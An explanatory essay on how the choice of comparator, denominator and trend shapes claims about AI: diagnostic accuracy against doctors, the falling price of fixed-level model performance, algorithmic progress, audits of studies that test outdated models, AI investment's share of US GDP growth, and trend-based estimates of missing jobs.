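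The same review can support the claim that generative AI diagnoses as well as doctors or that it diagnoses worse, depending on which doctors it is compared with. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024 and found that generative AI made the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time. According to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, AI's accuracy differed from that of non-expert physicians by 0.6 percentage points (p = 0.93) but was 15.8 points lower than that of experts (p = 0.007).

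An employer deciding whether AI could take over routine work can compare it with the average worker, provided that the sample consists of people who do that job. For a patient who would otherwise see a specialist, AI should be compared with specialists. The best of a large group is a more relevant comparator for whether AI can produce results beyond what people have achieved. To assess the risk that AI will help a novice do something dangerous, researchers need to compare novices who have AI with similar novices who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search, because comparing a model's solo score with experts' scores does not measure how much it helps a novice.

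### The price of a fixed level of performance

When the comparator is earlier AI, a claim that AI is getting cheaper can refer to the price of the newest model or to the price of matching an older one. Epoch AI studied the second. For each of several performance levels on six benchmarks, it found the cheapest model at each date that reached that level, then fitted an exponential trend to the prices. The price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

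Prices are per million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If the price falls from P₀ to P₁ over T years, the average yearly fall is a factor of

(P₀ / P₁)^(1/T)

In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. The price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen by a factor of 312.5 in 1.75 years, or about 27-fold per year. The table shows the same calculation for other performance levels in Epoch AI's data, along with the rates implied by Epoch AI's fitted trends.

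| Level to match | First price | Last price | Yearly fall, first to last price | Yearly fall, fitted trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on general knowledge (MMLU) | $2.00, March 2023 | $0.07, October 2024 | 8 times | 9 times |
| GPT-4 on GPQA | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 27 times | 40 times |
| GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA | $15.00, November 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 80 times | 47 times |
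| GPT-4o on GPQA | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | 1,160 times | 870 times |

The three GPQA rows all end on the same day, with Phi 4. The price of GPT-4o-level performance fell by far the fastest, even though its total fall was the smallest of the three, because it took only seven months. This trend is close to the top of Epoch AI's range and is based on four prices. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines are recent and may not last. When it dropped data from before 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50 to 200 times a year.

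The end date also matters. By May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash matched GPT-4's GPQA score for $0.13. An analyst who ended the comparison there would calculate that the price fell by a factor of 133 per year instead of 27, because it barely changed over the next seven months.

A customer who always bought OpenAI's newest general model would have saved much less. GPT-4o came out three days after Gemini 1.5 Flash and cost $7.50, a fifth of GPT-4's original price. Over the same 14 months, the price of GPT-4-level performance fell 288-fold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of prices by market tier. The price of a token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, so it fell by factors of only 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Models within a tier also improve, so these rates leave out much of what customers gained.

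The measured fall in cost also depends on the task and the unit of cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price trends because they use many more tokens, so their price per token understates what a task costs. When it checked other models, the total cost of running benchmarks fell at rates similar to the price per token, though in the case with the largest discrepancy it fell 200-fold a year instead of 400-fold.

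The line-fitting method can matter more than the choice of benchmark. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a post on LessWrong, fitted a trend to the cost of reaching a fixed score on a coding benchmark in three ways. Minimising the errors in cost gave a halving time of 2.43 months, minimising the errors in time gave 1.03 months, and treating the two symmetrically gave 1.41 months. These correspond to yearly cost reductions by factors of about 31, 3,200 and 365. With such scattered points over a short period, none of these rates is precise enough to extrapolate several years ahead.

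Falling prices are not a direct measure of better technology, because some of the decline may also come from competition. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that prices fell more slowly, and at more similar rates across performance levels, when it compared only models with open licences. It suggests that cheap open models may have pushed down the prices of later proprietary ones.

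A business whose task doesn't change, such as sorting customer emails, should track the price of the performance level it needs, while one that always wants the strongest model should track the price of whichever model is strongest, preferably per completed task. The median of 50 times a year does not describe either case well.

### Algorithmic progress

Developers also compare new AI with old AI when they measure "algorithmic progress", the reduction in computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a widely used estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year.

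Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They trained small language models with and without common improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but testing all the improvements at once gave a factor of only 7.9. Even with estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was less than 100.

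They found a likely explanation in the difference between two designs. LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, read text one token at a time. Transformers, which have largely replaced them, process many tokens in parallel. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy standard and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so the reported gain depends on the model size at which researchers measure it. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 times by extrapolating to the computing budget that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, which is well below that of the largest models. At a very small budget, the gain was only about 20 times, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over a decade.

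The choice of reference algorithm can determine whether there is any progress to report. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as an old one this year, and its advantage doubles whenever computing power quadruples. If developers quadruple their computing power every year, the measured advantage will be 10, then 20, then 40, even though neither design has changed. If the reference is instead the new design without one feature, and that feature always halves the computing power needed, the advantage will be 2 every year and measured progress will be zero.

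Gundlach and colleagues calculated efficiency gains for a real example: mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, trained with more computing power each year. Their efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stayed at twice that of ordinary transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a tiny fraction of the size of leading models. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, in which case their own comparator was too weak. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged, based on published results for many models, that improvements that grow with scale had a negligible effect. The controlled experiments are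 better evidence that the effect exists, but they do not show how large it is in leading models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress mostly favoured large models, but suggests this may be because researchers expected computing power to keep growing and so looked for methods that work at large scale. If that growth stopped, they might look for other kinds of improvement. Progress measured against LSTMs is therefore a reasonable description of how far the field has come since 2012, but a weak guide to what would happen without more computing power. A developer deciding whether to adopt a new method needs to compare it with the method it already uses, at the model size it plans to train.

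### Studies of old models

The comparators discussed so far have often made AI look better than it is. Academic studies can have the opposite effect, because researchers may test an old or cheap model and then draw conclusions about "AI" in general. To measure how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, started with 112,303 search results dated between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields.

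One study used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing. Across the 12,668 papers for which this gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

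The size of the gap depends heavily on when each paper's tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text included this information, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests in the others took place 180 days before publication.

| How the audit dates the tests | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication, unless stated | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, unless stated | 10.45 |
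| 365 days before publication, unless stated | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date | 3.52 |

The papers with stated dates are the most direct evidence, but they are not typical, because medical papers are much more likely to give a date than coding papers. Under every assumption, the median paper tested a model behind the frontier, but the headline figure of 10.45 could be too high by a factor of about three. Many papers refer only to "ChatGPT", which the audit usually treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Assigning a more likely version by date lowered the median to 9.01.

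Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and that this was becoming more common. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

Newer models generally perform better, so an old model's result tends to understate what current AI can do, whether the finding is favourable or unfavourable. The audit found that the gap did not differ significantly between papers with negative and positive conclusions, which is evidence against the idea that sceptical researchers are especially likely to choose weak models. The audit did not rerun any of the studies, so it cannot show how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

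Testing an old model understates how well AI performs relative to humans, while using a weak human comparison group overstates it. Suppose an old model scores 68 on a test, a current model 82, an average worker 65 and an expert 80. The old model beats the average worker by 3 points and trails the expert by 12. The current model beats the worker by 17 points and the expert by 2. Comparing the old model with the average worker gives nearly the same margin as comparing the current model with the expert, but only because the 14-point gap between the models happens to nearly offset the 15-point gap between the worker and the expert.

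The review of 83 diagnostic studies includes nothing published after June 2024, so the 15.8-point deficit it found against experts fairly summarizes the models in those studies but is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. A hospital should test the exact product and settings it plans to use, even if stronger models exist. A government trying to learn whether any AI system has a dangerous ability should test the strongest one it can get, with reasoning and tools switched on.

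## AI's share of economic growth and its share of the economy

Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Lichtenberg reported that, by Furman's calculation, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% without these two categories.

BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2025) put GDP growth at an annual rate of −0.6% in the first quarter and 3.8% in the second, an average of about 1.6% for the half-year. Computing equipment and software contributed about 1.45 percentage points of that, or 92%, and everything else contributed about 0.1 points.

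Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown faster. He guessed, "in very rough terms", that this faster growth might have replaced about half of the growth that the boom added. On that guess, the economy would have grown by about 0.9% without the boom, and the boom caused a little under half of total growth.

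### Dividing by a small number

A component's share of growth is its contribution divided by total growth, so the share rises when the component adds more or when total growth is lower. The table keeps AI spending's contribution at 0.73 of a percentage point, the Federal Reserve economists' estimate for the first quarter of 2026, and changes only total growth.

| Total growth | From AI spending | From everything else | AI's share of growth |
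|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 0.73 points | 3.57 points | 17% |
| 2.1% | 0.73 points | 1.37 points | 35% |
| 0.5% | 0.73 points | −0.23 points | 146% |

*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports the 4.3% growth rate for the third quarter of 2026. BEA published the other two rates, 2.1% for the first quarter of 2026 and 0.5% for the last quarter of 2025. AI spending adds the same amount to growth in each row, but its share of growth is more than eight times as large in the last row as in the first.

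A component's share of growth passes 100% when the rest of the economy subtracts from growth. This happens often, because the accounts subtract imports, and inventories and trade swing widely from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2025, net exports (exports minus imports) added 4.83 percentage points to growth of 3.8% (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), or 127% of the total. Imports fell that quarter after companies had rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs took effect.

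Several components can each truthfully be said to "account for most" of growth when others subtract from it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 paper by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, reports that consumer spending contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.7 in the second. The average, 1.05 points, was about two-thirds of growth in that half-year, while computing equipment and software supplied 92%. Together the two shares add up to nearly 160%, and the remaining components come to about minus 60%.

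When GDP shrinks, a positive contribution becomes a negative share of growth, which means little. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that technology investment, after subtracting imports, contributed almost 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025. With growth at −0.6%, its share was about −50%. BEA has since revised growth in that quarter to 0.1%, so the same contribution would now be a share of about 300%.

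A well-known claim about jobs had the same weakness. In April 2012, Mitt Romney's presidential campaign said that women had suffered 92.3% of the job losses under President Obama. The arithmetic was correct, since the number of US jobs had fallen by 740,000 since January 2009 and the number held by women had fallen by 683,000. But the 740,000 was a small net change resulting from much larger losses and gains. Most of men's job losses had come earlier in the recession, and men had since regained many jobs. Measured from December 2007, when the recession began, women's share of the losses was about 40%.

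### What the Federal Reserve economists counted

The national accounts have no line for AI, so anyone calculating its contribution must choose categories that approximate it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note from July, uses software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment, then adjusts for trade in computers, peripherals and parts.

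They calculated each category's contribution to annualised growth, in percentage points, with a formula that amounts to

C = 4·s₀·g + s₁·(A − 4G)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the category's shares of current-dollar GDP in the previous quarter and this one. Inflation-adjusted growth over the quarter, in percent, is g for the category and G for GDP. A is GDP growth at a compound annual rate. Nearly all the contribution comes from the first term. If a category is 1% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter, it contributes 4 × 0.01 × 10, or 0.4 percentage points. The second term assigns each category part of the small difference between compounding a quarterly rate and multiplying it by four. If GDP grows by 0.5% in the quarter, the second term adds less than a thousandth of a point to this category's contribution.

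The trade adjustment matters far more. GDP measures what people and firms produce within a country, but investment includes equipment made anywhere. If a US company buys a foreign-made server for $1 million, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. GDP adds investment and subtracts imports, so it doesn't change. The subtraction removes foreign production that was counted in investment and doesn't mean that the import reduced American output.

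Some imported computers go to households rather than data centres, and the accounts do not separate the two. Soto and colleagues therefore counted only a fraction of computer imports, w = CG/(CG + CS), where CG is imports of all capital goods and CS is imports of consumer goods other than food and cars. They treated exports the same way.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives the results for two quarters. The gross figure for early 2026 and the shares below are calculated from those results and the growth rates published at the time.

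| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross contribution of AI spending | 0.75 points | 1.18 points |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 points | −0.45 points |
| Net contribution | 0.14 points | 0.73 points |
| Total GDP growth | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Gross share of growth | 150% | 56% |
| Net share of growth | 28% | 35% |

The gross share fell by almost two-thirds from one quarter to the next, while the net share rose. The gross contribution measures how much demand AI companies are creating, wherever their suppliers are located, while the net contribution is the better estimate of what the spending added to production in the United States.

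The net figure depends heavily on the weight w. If w was 60% for both imports and exports in early 2026, subtracting all the trade in computers would have taken off 0.75 points instead of 0.45. The net contribution would have been 0.43 points, about a fifth of growth instead of a third.

Soto and colleagues also acknowledge that their power category includes electrical equipment for ordinary factories and utilities. They left out communications equipment, which data centres need, because the official category also covers mobile phones and broadcasting. The trade adjustment is also narrower than the spending it is meant to correct. Axios cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, who found that computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports. The rest includes networking gear, electrical equipment and cooling systems. Some of that foreign-made equipment is probably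 still counted in the net contribution, which would make 0.73 too high.

### How revisions moved the share

BEA first estimates a quarter's GDP growth about a month after the quarter ends, then revises the estimate as more data arrive. Its first figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 2.0%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered it to 1.6% in May, and *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised it to 2.1% in June. In September, BEA raised it to 2.5% in an annual update that covered every quarter back to early 2021.

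By contrast, estimates of the previous quarter's growth mostly fell. Quartz reported that BEA's second estimate was 0.7%, half the first. BEA cut it to 0.5% in April, and Brown's November figures put it at 0.2%. The table divides the Federal Reserve economists' net contribution figures by each successive growth estimate.

| Estimate | Q4 2025 growth | Share if AI added 0.14 points | Q1 2026 growth | Share if AI added 0.73 points |
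|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 10% | 2.0% | 37% |
| Second | 0.7% | 20% | 1.6% | 46% |
| Third | 0.5% | 28% | 2.1% | 35% |
| After the annual update | 0.2% | 70% | 2.5% | 29% |

Revisions to the denominator alone multiply the first share by seven and change which quarter has the larger share. After the annual update, AI's share of growth looks more than twice as large in the quarter when AI added a fifth as much to growth as in the other quarter. Rounding also makes the share uncertain when growth is this low. A published growth rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the 70% share could be anything from 56% to 93%.

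Revisions also change the numerator. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, citing the same economists, put AI's net contribution in early 2026 at 0.63 points of 1.6% growth, or 39%. Axios reported 0.73 points of 2.1%, or 35%. The two versions probably differ because BEA had raised its growth estimate, mainly after finding that imports were lower than it first thought, and lower computer imports would also have raised AI's net contribution. AI's share fell even though its contribution rose, because total growth rose proportionally more.

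Furman's 92% is also out of date. BEA now puts growth in the first two quarters of 2025 at 0.1% and 4.0%, or about 2.0% for the half-year. If computing equipment and software still contributed 1.45 points, their share would be about 71%. An exact update would also need BEA's revised figures for the two categories.

### Rival estimates for 2025

Before any of these revisions, analysts had already published very different shares for the first half of 2025.

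| What the estimate counts | Share of growth, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment and software, gross (Furman) | 92% |
| AI-driven investment, gross (Evercore ISI) | 70% |
| Output of technology industries (Carpinelli and colleagues) | about 40% |
| Information-processing equipment and software, net of imports (calculated from Carpinelli and colleagues) | about 28% |

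The first and last rows count the same categories of investment and have identical growth rates in the denominator, but subtracting technology imports reduces the share by more than two-thirds. Carpinelli and colleagues found that imports of computers and peripherals grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter, so a large part of that quarter's investment surge went to foreign manufacturers. Some of it was probably also early buying to avoid tariffs.

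Economists can measure GDP by adding up spending on final goods and services or the value that each industry produces. The third row, from Carpinelli and colleagues, uses the second method for makers of computers and electronics, data-processing and internet companies, and computer systems designers. This captures sales of cloud computing and AI services as well as investment, but it overstates AI's contribution because it also includes much ordinary information technology.

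Adding the third quarter of 2025 to the window lowers technology investment's share of growth. GDP grew by 4.3% that quarter, and technology investment net of imports contributed only 0.2 points, or about 5% of the growth. Axios' *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy* (2025) credited consumers for most of the growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put the net share for the first three quarters at around 20%, although their rounded quarterly figures imply a share closer to 15%.

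Goldman Sachs went further and argued that AI investment had added basically nothing to growth in 2025, because imports offset it entirely. The bank's economists had earlier estimated that AI had raised "true" GDP by $160 billion since 2022 but officially measured GDP by only $45 billion (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*), or about 0.3 and 0.1 points of growth a year. They argued that the official accounts treat some AI hardware, such as chips, as an input to other products, so it counts towards GDP only when someone buys the final product.

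In *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, the investment research company Morningstar rejected the estimate of zero and calculated from official figures that AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025. It argued that the lower estimate leaves out data centres' buildings and non-computing equipment, as well as AI services that companies buy and the accounts record as investment in intangible assets. Morningstar also thinks that BEA undermeasures investment in computing equipment, and that correcting this would raise the contribution to 0.6 points.

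According to figures Quartz reported in March 2026, the economy grew by 2.1% in 2025, so AI's contribution of 0.4 percentage points was 19% of growth. Better measurement would raise total growth as well as AI's contribution, so Morningstar's higher figure of 0.6 points should be divided by about 2.3 rather than 2.1, which gives 26%.

Morningstar's estimate of 0.4 is close to 0.37, the average of Carpinelli and colleagues' three quarterly estimates. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, also estimated about 0.4 for the spending he could plausibly link to AI in early 2025. These estimates use much of the same official data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate measurements would be. Still, a small positive contribution looks more likely than zero. Morningstar's and Goldman Sachs's estimates based on the official figures differ by only about 0.4 percentage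 points.

### The second and third quarters of 2026

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the Dutch bank ING, Knightley (2026) calculated AI's share of growth under three definitions. The results show how much the choice of categories matters.

| What ING counted | Q2 2026 | Average of last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction | 50% | 47% |
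| Computers, peripherals and software | 44% | 43% |
| The same, less net imports of computers, peripherals and chips | 36% | 37% |

Knightley considers the first definition too broad, because information-processing equipment includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers. He prefers the third definition, but it still counts ordinary office computers and all software, so he rounds the resulting figure down to about one-third.

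All of ING's shares use growth over the previous twelve months, whereas the Federal Reserve economists and Furman used annualised growth over one or two quarters. The longer window makes the denominator steadier but is slower to show a change. Quarterly growth rates within those twelve months ranged from 4.4% in one quarter to 0.5% in the next. ING's net share barely differs from its four-quarter average. The 36% and the 35% for the first quarter use different categories, import adjustments and windows, so they are not consecutive readings of one series.

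Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) compared quarterly investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and chips. The two roughly cancelled out except in the second quarter, which fits ING's finding that AI investment made a sizeable net contribution in the spring.

The first estimate for the third quarter showed growth of 3.4%. Investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and in software at 9.6%, according to Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. If Furman's 4% of GDP was divided evenly between the two categories, together they added about 0.9 of a percentage point, or roughly a quarter of total growth, before subtracting imports. The economist James Hamilton judged in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment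 had again made a big contribution but that its net contribution was "more modest". He attributed most of the pickup from the previous quarter to inventories.

BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth to 4.3% in November. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because BEA had new data on software prices. The revision therefore raised the contribution of AI-related categories along with total growth. Dividing their earlier 0.9-point contribution by the new total, which gives 21%, would mix old and new data.

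Statisticians calculate real growth by dividing spending by a price index, so a lower estimate of inflation gives a higher estimate of growth, even if companies spend no more on software. The choice of price index is unusually important for AI because the quality of what people buy changes so fast. The newsletter Import AI quotes an estimate by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. If the sector had begun the year at 0.4% of GDP, the standard formula would put its contribution to economic growth at more than 10 percentage points, far above the figure calculated with conventional price indexes.

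### AI investment as a share of GDP

AI's share of the economy is steadier than its share of growth because its denominator, GDP, never comes close to zero. It still depends on what the analyst counts.

| Measure | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in information-processing equipment and software | First half of 2025 | 4% |
| Capital spending of large technology companies | First nine months of 2025 | about 1.2% |
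| Output of the AI sector | 2025 | about 0.8% |

The first figure, from Furman, includes every business computer and accounting program in the country. The second uses Carpinelli and colleagues' total of more than $275 billion for nine months, which includes investment outside the United States and investment unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment were only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns warehouses and delivery vehicles. The last figure, an estimate from Korinek and McKelvey, measures production rather than investment.

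Epoch AI tries to separate AI from ordinary computing by extending the 2015–2022 trend in investment in computers and peripherals, as a share of GDP, to the present and attributing any spending above it to AI. It then adds official figures for data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. For that estimate, it calculates the size of the world market from one manufacturer's sales and market share, assigns 70% of it to the United States and adds some of Nvidia's equipment.

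Suppose, using invented numbers, that computers' share of GDP fell steadily from 0.70% in 2015 to 0.56% in 2022, then rose to 1.10% in 2026. If the share had kept falling by 0.02 percentage points a year, it would have reached 0.48% in 2026, so the method attributes 0.62% of GDP to AI. An analyst who assumed the share would have stayed at its 2022 level would attribute 0.54%. The gap between the two baselines is 0.08 points in 2026 and would double by 2030.

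Soto and colleagues write that an extended pre-2023 baseline can approximate the AI component of computer spending, but becomes less reliable over time as other trends affect ordinary computer spending. The method would overstate AI investment if businesses replaced ageing office computers, and understate it if they cut other computer spending to pay for AI. Epoch AI acknowledges both possibilities.

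Epoch AI also has some evidence that its method works so far. Growth in computer investment since mid-2023 closely matches net US imports of AI chips and the growth in Nvidia's sales to American customers, neither of which depends on the 2015–2022 trend. This makes the method a more credible way to estimate the level of AI investment than counting all computers and software as AI. However, Epoch AI does not subtract imports, so its figure measures how much of the economy's spending goes to data centres and is a poor measure of how much they contribute to US production.

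### What the economy would have done without the boom

All these accounting contributions hold everything else fixed, but the actual effect of the AI boom includes any changes it caused in the rest of the economy.

Some of those effects reduce growth. Data centres compete with other projects for builders, electricity and credit. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports that firms cannot find construction workers, though he notes that deportations have also reduced the supply. Prices for computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades before the boom, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Knightley found that business investment outside technology shrank year on year for six quarters in a row.

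Economists would expect this pattern if AI were crowding out other investment, but it doesn't prove that AI is doing so. Higher mortgage rates, tariffs and the end of government support for chip factories could have caused some of the decline. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, wrote that data centres had "squeezed out" home building, but Knightley attributes weak home building to mortgage rates and high house prices.

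AI may have helped to raise those mortgage rates, in which case the two explanations overlap. Baker reports that many people think AI spending accounts for most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in the yield on ten-year government bonds. He is not sure he agrees, because investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher. Morningstar goes further, suggesting that if the Federal Reserve responds to AI spending by tightening policy until total demand returns to the level it wanted, the boom would mainly raise interest rates and add little growth, even though the accounting contribution could still be 0.4 points or more.

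Share prices have risen enormously since late 2022, which also adds to growth because households with more wealth spend more. Econbrowser cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2% growth in consumer spending in 2025. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so the estimate implies that rising wealth added roughly two-thirds of a percentage point to GDP growth. AI was not responsible for all of the increase in wealth, but even half of that increase would have added nearly as much to growth as Morningstar estimates AI investment contributed directly.

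Knightley's own estimate is smaller, and it is a level that could easily be mistaken for a contribution to growth. Household financial wealth rose by $33 trillion after the release of ChatGPT. He assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, or about $500 billion in total, and spreads that evenly over the period to get $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. This is how much higher spending is, not how much it grew in the latest quarter, so it can't be added to the 0.73 points from AI investment.

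The causal effect could therefore be well above or well below the accounting contribution. Furman's guess that other sectors would have replaced half of that contribution is a reasonable starting point, but it is only a guess. The claim that the US economy would have stagnated without AI is true only if nothing would have replaced the AI spending. Few economists believe that, and Furman, who calculated the 92% figure, does not.

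### The dot-com comparison

The AI boom is bigger than the technology boom of the late 1990s when measured by contribution to growth. *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, a St. Louis Fed post by Rubinton and Patro (2026), found that AI-related categories contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, before subtracting imports, and that similar categories contributed 0.81 points in 2000, according to Peer Labs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026).

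The gap between the two periods is wider as a share of growth than in percentage points. Growth averaged 2.5% over those three quarters of 2025 and about 2.9% over the quarters of 2000, so the shares are 39% and 28%. The 2025 share is 11 percentage points higher, or about 40% in relative terms, while the contribution in percentage points was only 20% larger.

As a share of GDP, however, investment in information-processing equipment and software was higher in 2000, when it peaked at roughly 4.5%, than in early 2025, when Furman put it at 4%. Rapid growth since then may have closed that gap.

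The rankings differ because spending's contribution to GDP growth is approximately its share of GDP multiplied by its annual growth rate. Spending equal to 2% of GDP that grows by 50% contributes 1 percentage point, while spending equal to 4% of GDP that grows by 10% contributes 0.4 points. A boom therefore contributes most while it is accelerating from a low base, and can contribute nothing at its peak. If companies invested a record sum in AI in 2027 and the same sum in 2028, AI investment would contribute nothing to growth in 2028.

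The comparison with earlier booms also depends on which spending researchers count. Bivens counted only spending he could link to AI, and concluded that its contribution was small compared with those of earlier periods of rapid technology adoption, such as the late 1990s. Rubinton and Patro's broad categories suit a comparison between the late 1990s and today, because statisticians collected both sets of figures in much the same way. A narrow count is a fairer measure of AI, but comparing it with all computing and software spending in 2000 makes the current boom look too small. Adjusting for imports could also change which boom looks larger if companies now buy more of their hardware abroad than they did then, as seems likely.

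### Judging exposure to a fall in AI spending

AI's share of growth is useful for judging how much the current expansion depends on one kind of spending. In the first quarter of 2026, growth was 2.1% and AI's net contribution was 0.73 points. If AI spending and the related imports had stayed flat, all else equal, growth would have been about 1.4%. A finance ministry or central bank can start from that estimate when planning for the end of the boom. It should use the net contribution because foreign suppliers would bear part of any slowdown.

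An actual fall in AI spending would reduce growth more, and estimating by how much requires knowing AI investment as a share of GDP. Suppose AI investment is 2% of GDP and half of it is spent on imports. If it fell by a quarter in a year, that would cut investment by 0.5% of GDP and US production by 0.25%. AI's net contribution to growth would go from 0.73 to −0.25 percentage points, a swing of almost one point. If AI investment were 4% of GDP and AI's share of growth before the fall were still 35%, the same percentage fall would reduce production by 0.5%, and the swing would be about 1.2 points.

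Share prices would probably fall at the same time. Econbrowser calculated in August that if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026, consumer spending growth would slow by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point. Baker thinks both investment and consumption depend on AI, and concludes that the economy is vulnerable to a collapse. But lower interest rates and cheaper builders and electricity would help other industries recover, which is the mechanism Furman had in mind. The recovery would take time, because a developer who could not afford to build houses during the boom would need months or years to build them afterwards.

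## How an assumed trend creates missing jobs and productivity gains

Researchers often estimate AI's effect on jobs in much the same way as Epoch AI estimates AI investment. They extend the employment trend from before AI came into wide use and, if actual employment is below it, attribute some or all of the shortfall to AI. The same method can produce an AI productivity gain when output per hour is above its earlier trend. In both cases, the gap also includes the effects of every other change since the trend period ended, as well as any error in the trend.

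### How a small error in the growth rate builds up

Suppose 60 million people work in a group of occupations when the trend period ends. One analyst extends the trend at 1.5% a year and another at 1.2%, perhaps because they fitted their trends to slightly different years.

| Years after the trend period | Jobs at 1.5% a year | Jobs at 1.2% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.90 million | 60.72 million | 0.18 million |
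| 3 | 62.74 million | 62.19 million | 0.55 million |
| 6 | 65.61 million | 64.45 million | 1.15 million |
| 10 | 69.63 million | 67.60 million | 2.03 million |

If actual employment after six years is 64 million, the first analyst finds 1.6 million missing jobs and the second finds 450,000. Their trends differ by less than 2%, but the number of missing jobs is a small difference between two large numbers, projected and actual employment, so a small error in either can change it severalfold.

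If the assumed annual growth rate is off by Δg, the extended trend is off by about L₀·t·Δg after t years, where L₀ is starting employment. Compounding adds a little more. Fitting the trend to more years of data reduces the statistical uncertainty in the growth rate, but it can't show whether growth would have stayed the same. This is the uncertainty about the model that Leamer called M.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

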